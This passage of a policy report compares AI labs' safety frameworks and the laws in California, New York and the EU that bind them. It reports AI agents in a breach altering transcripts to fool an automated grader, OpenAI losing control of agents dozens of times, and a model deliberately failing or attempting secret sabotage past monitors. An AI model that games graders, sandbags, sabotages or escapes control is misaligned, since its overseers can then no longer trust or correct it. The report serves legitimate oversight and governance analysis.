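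OpenAI dropped the drills because it thought continuous attacks on its own safeguards would be a more durable approach. Such attacks show whether a safeguard holds, but OpenAI had wanted the drills to show how the organization would respond in an emergency, including under pressure from its own business and culture. The Hugging Face breach was an emergency of this kind.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman concluded that version 2 was clearly better but underspecified, and "totally inadequate" for misalignment. He welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence that he found extremely frustrating. Comparing the two versions supports his view, since OpenAI understood the problem better in 2025 than in 2023 but bound itself to fewer fixed duties.

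### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy more often and in smaller steps, except for a complete rewrite in February 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest in early December.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if protections are not ready | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; broader goals replace some detailed rules; adds a threshold for AI research | Looser on testing, wider in coverage |
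| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for state programs; splits the research threshold; drops a duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Clearer thresholds, looser on preparation |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's plans from its advice to the industry; adds a Roadmap and Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
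| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the research threshold by the pace of progress; confirms that Anthropic may always pause | Clearer |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new weapons | Clearer, and stricter on how much harm counts |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; guarantees the full Risk Report to 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser on the threshold, mixed on disclosure |

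With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year and admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that the required safety margin existed, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

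Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and few companies publish such a list about themselves. But in three of the four, it responded by changing the policy. It doubled the three-month interval between tests, clarified the ambiguous passage and dropped the fixed margin. It had sensible reasons, since the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and nobody could calculate a reliable margin. Still, the old rules were specific enough for Anthropic to break, and the changes made them harder to break.

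### What version 3.0 changed

Through May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the promise to pause appeared in the first version and in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what competitors did. It now keeps one list of measures it plans to take on its own and another of measures it recommends to the whole industry. The table shows both lists as of version 3.4.

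| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams much more likely |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
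| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the systems' abilities, behavior and monitoring, and on the overall risk | Argue convincingly that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyze all critical AI development; test alignment systematically; publish externally reviewed reports | Protect the model against leading states and against insiders, including the chief executive; allow for AI systems having manipulated the evidence |

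For known weapons and misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations but does not guarantee it. The gap is widest for automated research, where Anthropic's list is mostly projects and reports, while the recommendation is a standard of safety that a developer must show it has reached. A company could finish every project on the list without meeting that standard.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out projects and goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them.

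One of Anthropic's goals was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. This goal posed a research problem and had a measurable result. Another goal, which Anthropic reported achieving in April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals.

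Risk Reports are the other main addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risk from all its public models and from any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. It must describe the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also explain any missed Roadmap goals and any safeguards that differed from its previous description. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report.

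Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument on misalignment in eight claims, several with supporting claims of their own. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Critics can challenge each claim separately, as with a safety case. The report also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

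Anthropic must get an external review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic must also get a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, though that review can be private. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and receives an almost unredacted copy of the report. Apart from confidential details, the reviewer can publish what it likes, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. Separately, Anthropic must hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

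### The dispute over the lost pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show whether biological risks were low or high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Second, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

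The last reason is the strongest. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had already dealt with it by applying ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic says this worked at reasonable cost, and that the need to comply pushed it to build better filters against dangerous biological requests. The old policy had therefore succeeded at the one level where it had taken effect, but Anthropic changed it because it expected the next levels to be far more expensive, and because a pause by one careful company might simply leave frontier development to less careful ones.

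In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, writing for himself and not for Anthropic, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people could easily have got the false impression that Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

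The text of Anthropic's 2023 policy supports Karnofsky, since it had an exception for emergencies caused by reckless rivals. But Anthropic stressed its promise to pause when it introduced the policy to the public, so readers had reason to take the promise seriously. Karnofsky's defense would also weaken every other framework. If a prominent pledge was never binding because the company could revise it, then OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical threshold isn't binding either.

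Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, included version 3 in a list of complaints about the company because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied at length with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including support for California's SB 53, very strict biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they cannot replace an advance commitment, because outsiders learn about each choice only after the company has made it.

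METR's original proposal had also let a developer continue despite inadequate protections, but only after the developer had exhausted other options and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Version 3 likewise requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, but does not require it to show that it had no alternative.

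### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The revisions mostly added material, such as the manipulation threshold in September 2025 and the lower capability levels in April 2026. Google also dropped the sentence that tied its protocols to other developers' conduct, which made its framework firmer on paper shortly before Anthropic made its own less firm. But Google had never made a pledge as strong as the one Anthropic withdrew.

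### Changes made close to a threshold

Several revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI came shortly before the old rule would have mattered.

| Change | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: Anthropic drops its duty to define the next level's tests in advance | 22 May 2025: it activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | 52 days |
| 15 April 2025: OpenAI drops the "medium" release limit | July 2025: it treats a model as High in biology for the first time | About three months |
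| 14 May 2025: Anthropic removes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | 22 May 2025: it activates ASL-3 | 8 days |
| 24 February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge | 10 November 2026: it says it has met the research threshold | Eight and a half months |
| 8 July 2026: Anthropic narrows the research threshold | 15 July 2026: date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed it | 7 days |

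In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The commitment would have required it to define ASL-4 tests before launching its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, which is a fair point about the policy's design, but it dropped the commitment less than two months before the tests were due.

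Anthropic's narrowing of its research threshold in July 2026 turned out better than it first looked. The new wording excludes cases where AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic then gave METR a private version of its August report and other confidential data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

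Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that the threshold had been met (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The narrower wording therefore delayed the finding by at most four months. The external review had also worked as intended, although the policy did not automatically require it, because Anthropic had not classified any model as highly capable.

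The February change was more important because it reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out the lower of its two research thresholds. The old policy would have required adequate safeguards for a dangerous model before Anthropic could continue. Under the new one, crossing the research threshold triggers the planned projects, the rules on external review and the conditional promises about competitors. Even the review may not be compulsory yet unless the Trust asks for it, because the automatic requirement applies to a model that has itself crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model has.

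The direction of a company's rule changes is better evidence of its motive than their timing. Staff learn most about a threshold when their models get close to it, which is also when loosening it would be most convenient, so either motive could explain a revision made then. A company acting on what it has learned should tighten some rules and loosen others, while one acting for convenience would mostly loosen the rules that are about to delay a product.

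By this test, the critics have a good case about the rules that can stop work. OpenAI's release limit, Anthropic's pledge, and several duties to prepare or test in advance all became weaker. The main exception is that OpenAI lowered its threshold for Critical in cybersecurity, which later contributed to delays. Anthropic's rules on reporting and outside review mostly became stricter over the same period. Those rules cost money and can embarrass the company, but they rarely prevent a model's release.

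The case for letting companies revise their frameworks is still strong. If OpenAI had never revised its beta framework, it would be judging safeguards by a method that any competent jailbreak could defeat. xAI's old limits on test scores were precise but nearly useless. Companies could apply stricter rules at once and looser ones only to models whose training begins after the change. This would let them correct such mistakes while removing much of the temptation to loosen a rule, because the looser rule would not apply to the model they were about to release. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted such a delay.

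### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the document dates to December 2023, which is only partly right because version 2 replaced the risk levels, most of the categories and the release standard. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity keeps most of its 2023 wording, and the decision process is largely the same, including the rule that leadership can act without the advisory group.

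The breach exposed a weakness that a new version of the framework would need to address. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework bases the required safeguards on OpenAI's assessment of a model, so if OpenAI underestimates a model, it applies safeguards that are too weak, and nothing in the rules corrects the error until someone notices it. OpenAI now monitors every model above a general level of capability, which reduces this problem, but this practice is not part of version 2.

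No new version seems to have appeared by 5 December, three and a half months after the announcement, and two models rated Critical went on sale in that time. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. On 18 November, it described its safety cases and staged reviews without announcing a revised framework.

OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its published framework in several ways. In the November post, for example, it wrote that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has cut entire computing clusters off from the internet. OpenAI did this in direct response to the breach, and it significantly restricts research. But OpenAI has described the restriction only in a post, so the company could relax it without the review that a change to the framework requires. The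 framework also still lacks a Critical standard, which OpenAI expected in 2025 to work out before it needed one.

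## How laws in California, New York and the EU made frameworks binding

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need outside approval for any of these revisions, and they still don't. But California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a framework and follow it, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

These laws require developers to write a safety framework and follow it, but leave them to decide how capable a model must be before they have to act. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every model for two weeks before release. If the company releases a model after three days of testing, it has broken the law, even though no statute contains that requirement. A company that never made the promise could release the same model after three days without breaking the law.

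| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same, if anyone develops, deploys or operates them in New York | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Every signatory with a covered model |
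| What the public gets | The framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where necessary |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | The same | Sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
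| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

### California

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

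Every developer of such a model must publish some basic facts with each release, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must have a framework, and only they can be fined under the act. A well-funded start-up with little revenue therefore can't be fined for ignoring the duties that do apply to it.

A large developer's framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the developer also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this summary in a system card. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its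 assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

The duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents", which are defined narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

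The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, because nobody is known to have been injured. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents tried to trick an automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. But this happened during a hacking test, and OpenAI could dispute whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. These protections are important for enforcement because outsiders may be unable to tell when a developer has broken a promise about internal testing.

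### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the agreement removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares most of its definitions with SB 53, including the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

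New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", which California's SB 53 does not.

The bigger difference is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers will pay for. It can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York could tighten some of the duties without passing another law. A large developer must file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, or face a fine of $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's ownership and contact details but not the safety of its models.

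### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance in some other way for any of its models that the act covers.

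The EU's compute limit is a tenth of the American one. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. But in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more substance in a framework than either American law does. A signatory must define tiers of risk, explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", so in principle a signatory must improve it as better methods appear. At least once a year, the signatory must review whether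 the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it.

The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, sees much more than the public does. It gets the unredacted framework and a report on each model before the model goes on the market. After a serious incident, it gets an initial report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The public gets summaries where necessary.

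Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers described in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the act. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, a fine of 3 percent of sales would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Whether the Commission can use its powers well depends partly on staff, and the drafters urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

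### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI designates the document as its framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework for the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

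OpenAI's use of two documents affects which of its promises the law can enforce. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. But the Preparedness Framework is the document that requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The closest equivalent in the newer document is a statement that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels".

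On the plainest reading, OpenAI's strictest promise is still voluntary. But a court might read the two documents together, since OpenAI writes that both describe its practices. A misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could also violate SB 53, whichever document it concerned.

The newer document has stricter rules for revisions. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and present the changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the document covers fewer models, only those that meet the legal definitions, and applies to them mainly after release. It covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

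OpenAI sorts the risks into three tiers. For cyberattacks and weapons, the upper two closely follow High and Critical.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with known methods of attack | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help for experts | Complex tasks at below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Close to High | Same as High | Long tasks at roughly expert level; can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning |
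| 3 | Same as Critical | Same as Critical | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

The weapons category includes nuclear and radiological threats, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical ones. Manipulation has no tiers because OpenAI's approach to it is still exploratory. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory and may change substantially.

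The loss-of-control tiers add the most to the Preparedness Framework, which has no thresholds for a model's ability to deceive its developer or evade monitoring. OpenAI is also less committed to these tiers than to any others.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework in their system cards. The Midas Project objected in particular that those ratings do not cover loss of control.

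SB 53 gives the complaint a reasonable basis. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments conducted under its framework and their results. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it assesses models against tiers, and it promised to publish details of its assessments at launch. It may have assigned tiers in a confidential report to the EU, but that would not satisfy California's requirement to publish the results.

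However, OpenAI promised less than the press report suggests. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not tie specific safeguards to them. The report describes a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories, with particular safeguards for each tier. OpenAI also promised to publish the details "in system cards or in other reporting", so they need not be in the system card.

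The complaint is weakest for cyberattacks and weapons, where the missing labels would have added almost nothing to what the public already knew. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, so a reader can work out that it belongs in tier 3 for cyberattacks and tier 2 for weapons. The complaint is also weak for manipulation, because OpenAI has not defined tiers for it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

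However, nobody can infer the loss-of-control tier from the other ratings. OpenAI tested Astra for misaligned behavior, including attempts to get around controls, and published the results under other headings. Some results suggest tier 2, since one monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate failures. But another monitor caught nearly all of its attempts at secret sabotage, which suggests Astra could not yet reliably evade detection. OpenAI could have defended either tier 1 or tier 2, and a published decision would have shown how it weighed this evidence.

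OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. That response does not explain why the tiers are missing. Even so, a violation would be hard to prove, given the words "where appropriate and practicable" and the "exploratory" label on most of the loss-of-control tiers.

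If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, whose law is not yet in force.

### What California has done since

In response to the Hugging Face breach, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November 2026. He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California does not appear to have taken any public action over the missing tiers.

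IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both of which apply to all businesses. The complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents over two and a half days and states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

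The state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count differently. But Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework, so the general laws may put more pressure on OpenAI than the law written for frontier developers.

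An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the breach. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Whether the laws reward vague rules

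A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to 200 hours of expert testing and completes 180 risks a fine of up to $1 million, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing and completes 20 hours probably risks no penalty.

An earlier dispute shows how unclear wording can help a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model classed as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it could also act on its own for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it.

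The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the largely inadequate standards by which others judge them. Companies can also narrow the list of risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable" and "material". Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, pointed out that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

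The laws do give companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, but some were already vague. OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. A $1 million fine may also be too small to change how a company writes its rules, since it is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Damage to a company's reputation, or a lawsuit like California's, could cost far more.

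The American laws do a little to discourage vague frameworks. A developer has to address all ten subjects and publicly explain any material change. A company that deleted a clear threshold would attract attention, although the 30-day limit means the weaker rule could apply for a month before anyone outside the company heard of it. The EU goes further by requiring a signatory to justify its rules to a regulator and keep them in line with the state of the art, so a vague framework protects a company much less there than in California.

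### Amodei's outline and the FRONTIER Act

Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by having someone outside the company judge whether its rules are good enough. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law that would do this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarized his proposals:

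- Developers would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access".
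- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period would limit how fast AI could accelerate its own development. If each new model depended on help from the previous one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. At the pace OpenAI calls Critical, there would be thirteen a year. The limit would be much weaker if developers could make similar progress by releasing many small updates that did not count as new models.

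Representative Greg Casar thinks the outline does not go far enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first. On its own, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

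Conservative critics think the plan would help Anthropic. The American Conservative, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, argued that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers and that the likely evaluators are too close to Anthropic. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hot Air makes similar accusations about the wider AI safety movement.

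The concern about independence is serious, because an evaluator that depends on one developer's money or goodwill may hesitate to criticize that developer. METR has shown some independence by questioning Anthropic's position on the research threshold before the company changed that position. But a law should not have to rely on an evaluator's integrity. It could forbid financial ties and have the government choose the evaluator.

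The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would address part of this problem. It would require large developers to publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. The largest companies would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether the framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, so a vague framework could fail even if the company followed it.

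This stricter duty would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. That answers much of the objection about start-ups. The commentary also warns that too few organizations would qualify as assessors, and developers might wait months for a decision. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of the assessor market.

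The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

### OpenAI's shared capability limits

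Within hours of Amodei's outline, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared capability thresholds and limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

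At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, as described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

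perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going below a shared threshold.

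Perplexity is a poor measure of danger, although a single number would be harder to argue about than "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, added that OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do if one has learned to reason for longer or use tools. OpenAI would need its other tests to detect such differences.

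OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Amodei's outline is much clearer about this, because it would give the government power to stop a company. Without that power, OpenAI's plan would be another voluntary agreement, although common thresholds would make it harder for each developer to choose a threshold that suits it. OpenAI supports its case for shared standards by citing the competitive disadvantage from its own training pause in September.

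### Whether federal law will override the states

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration wants a single national framework and issued an executive order in December 2025 to curb state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Justice Department can challenge state laws in court, and the law firm Skadden warned that the RAISE Act might face such a challenge.

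In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules, with exceptions.

Anthropic's position has been more controversial. The company has said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. In the fall of 2026, a draft bill it had shared with congressional offices leaked. Under the draft, states would keep their powers over child protection, whistleblowers and liability, but federal rules would govern matters such as test disclosure and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

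Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this was not a very strong standard, and that a company's opening offer shows what it would settle for. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out ideas too new to turn into legal text. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Amodei's November outline would give the government more direct power to block models than the draft would.

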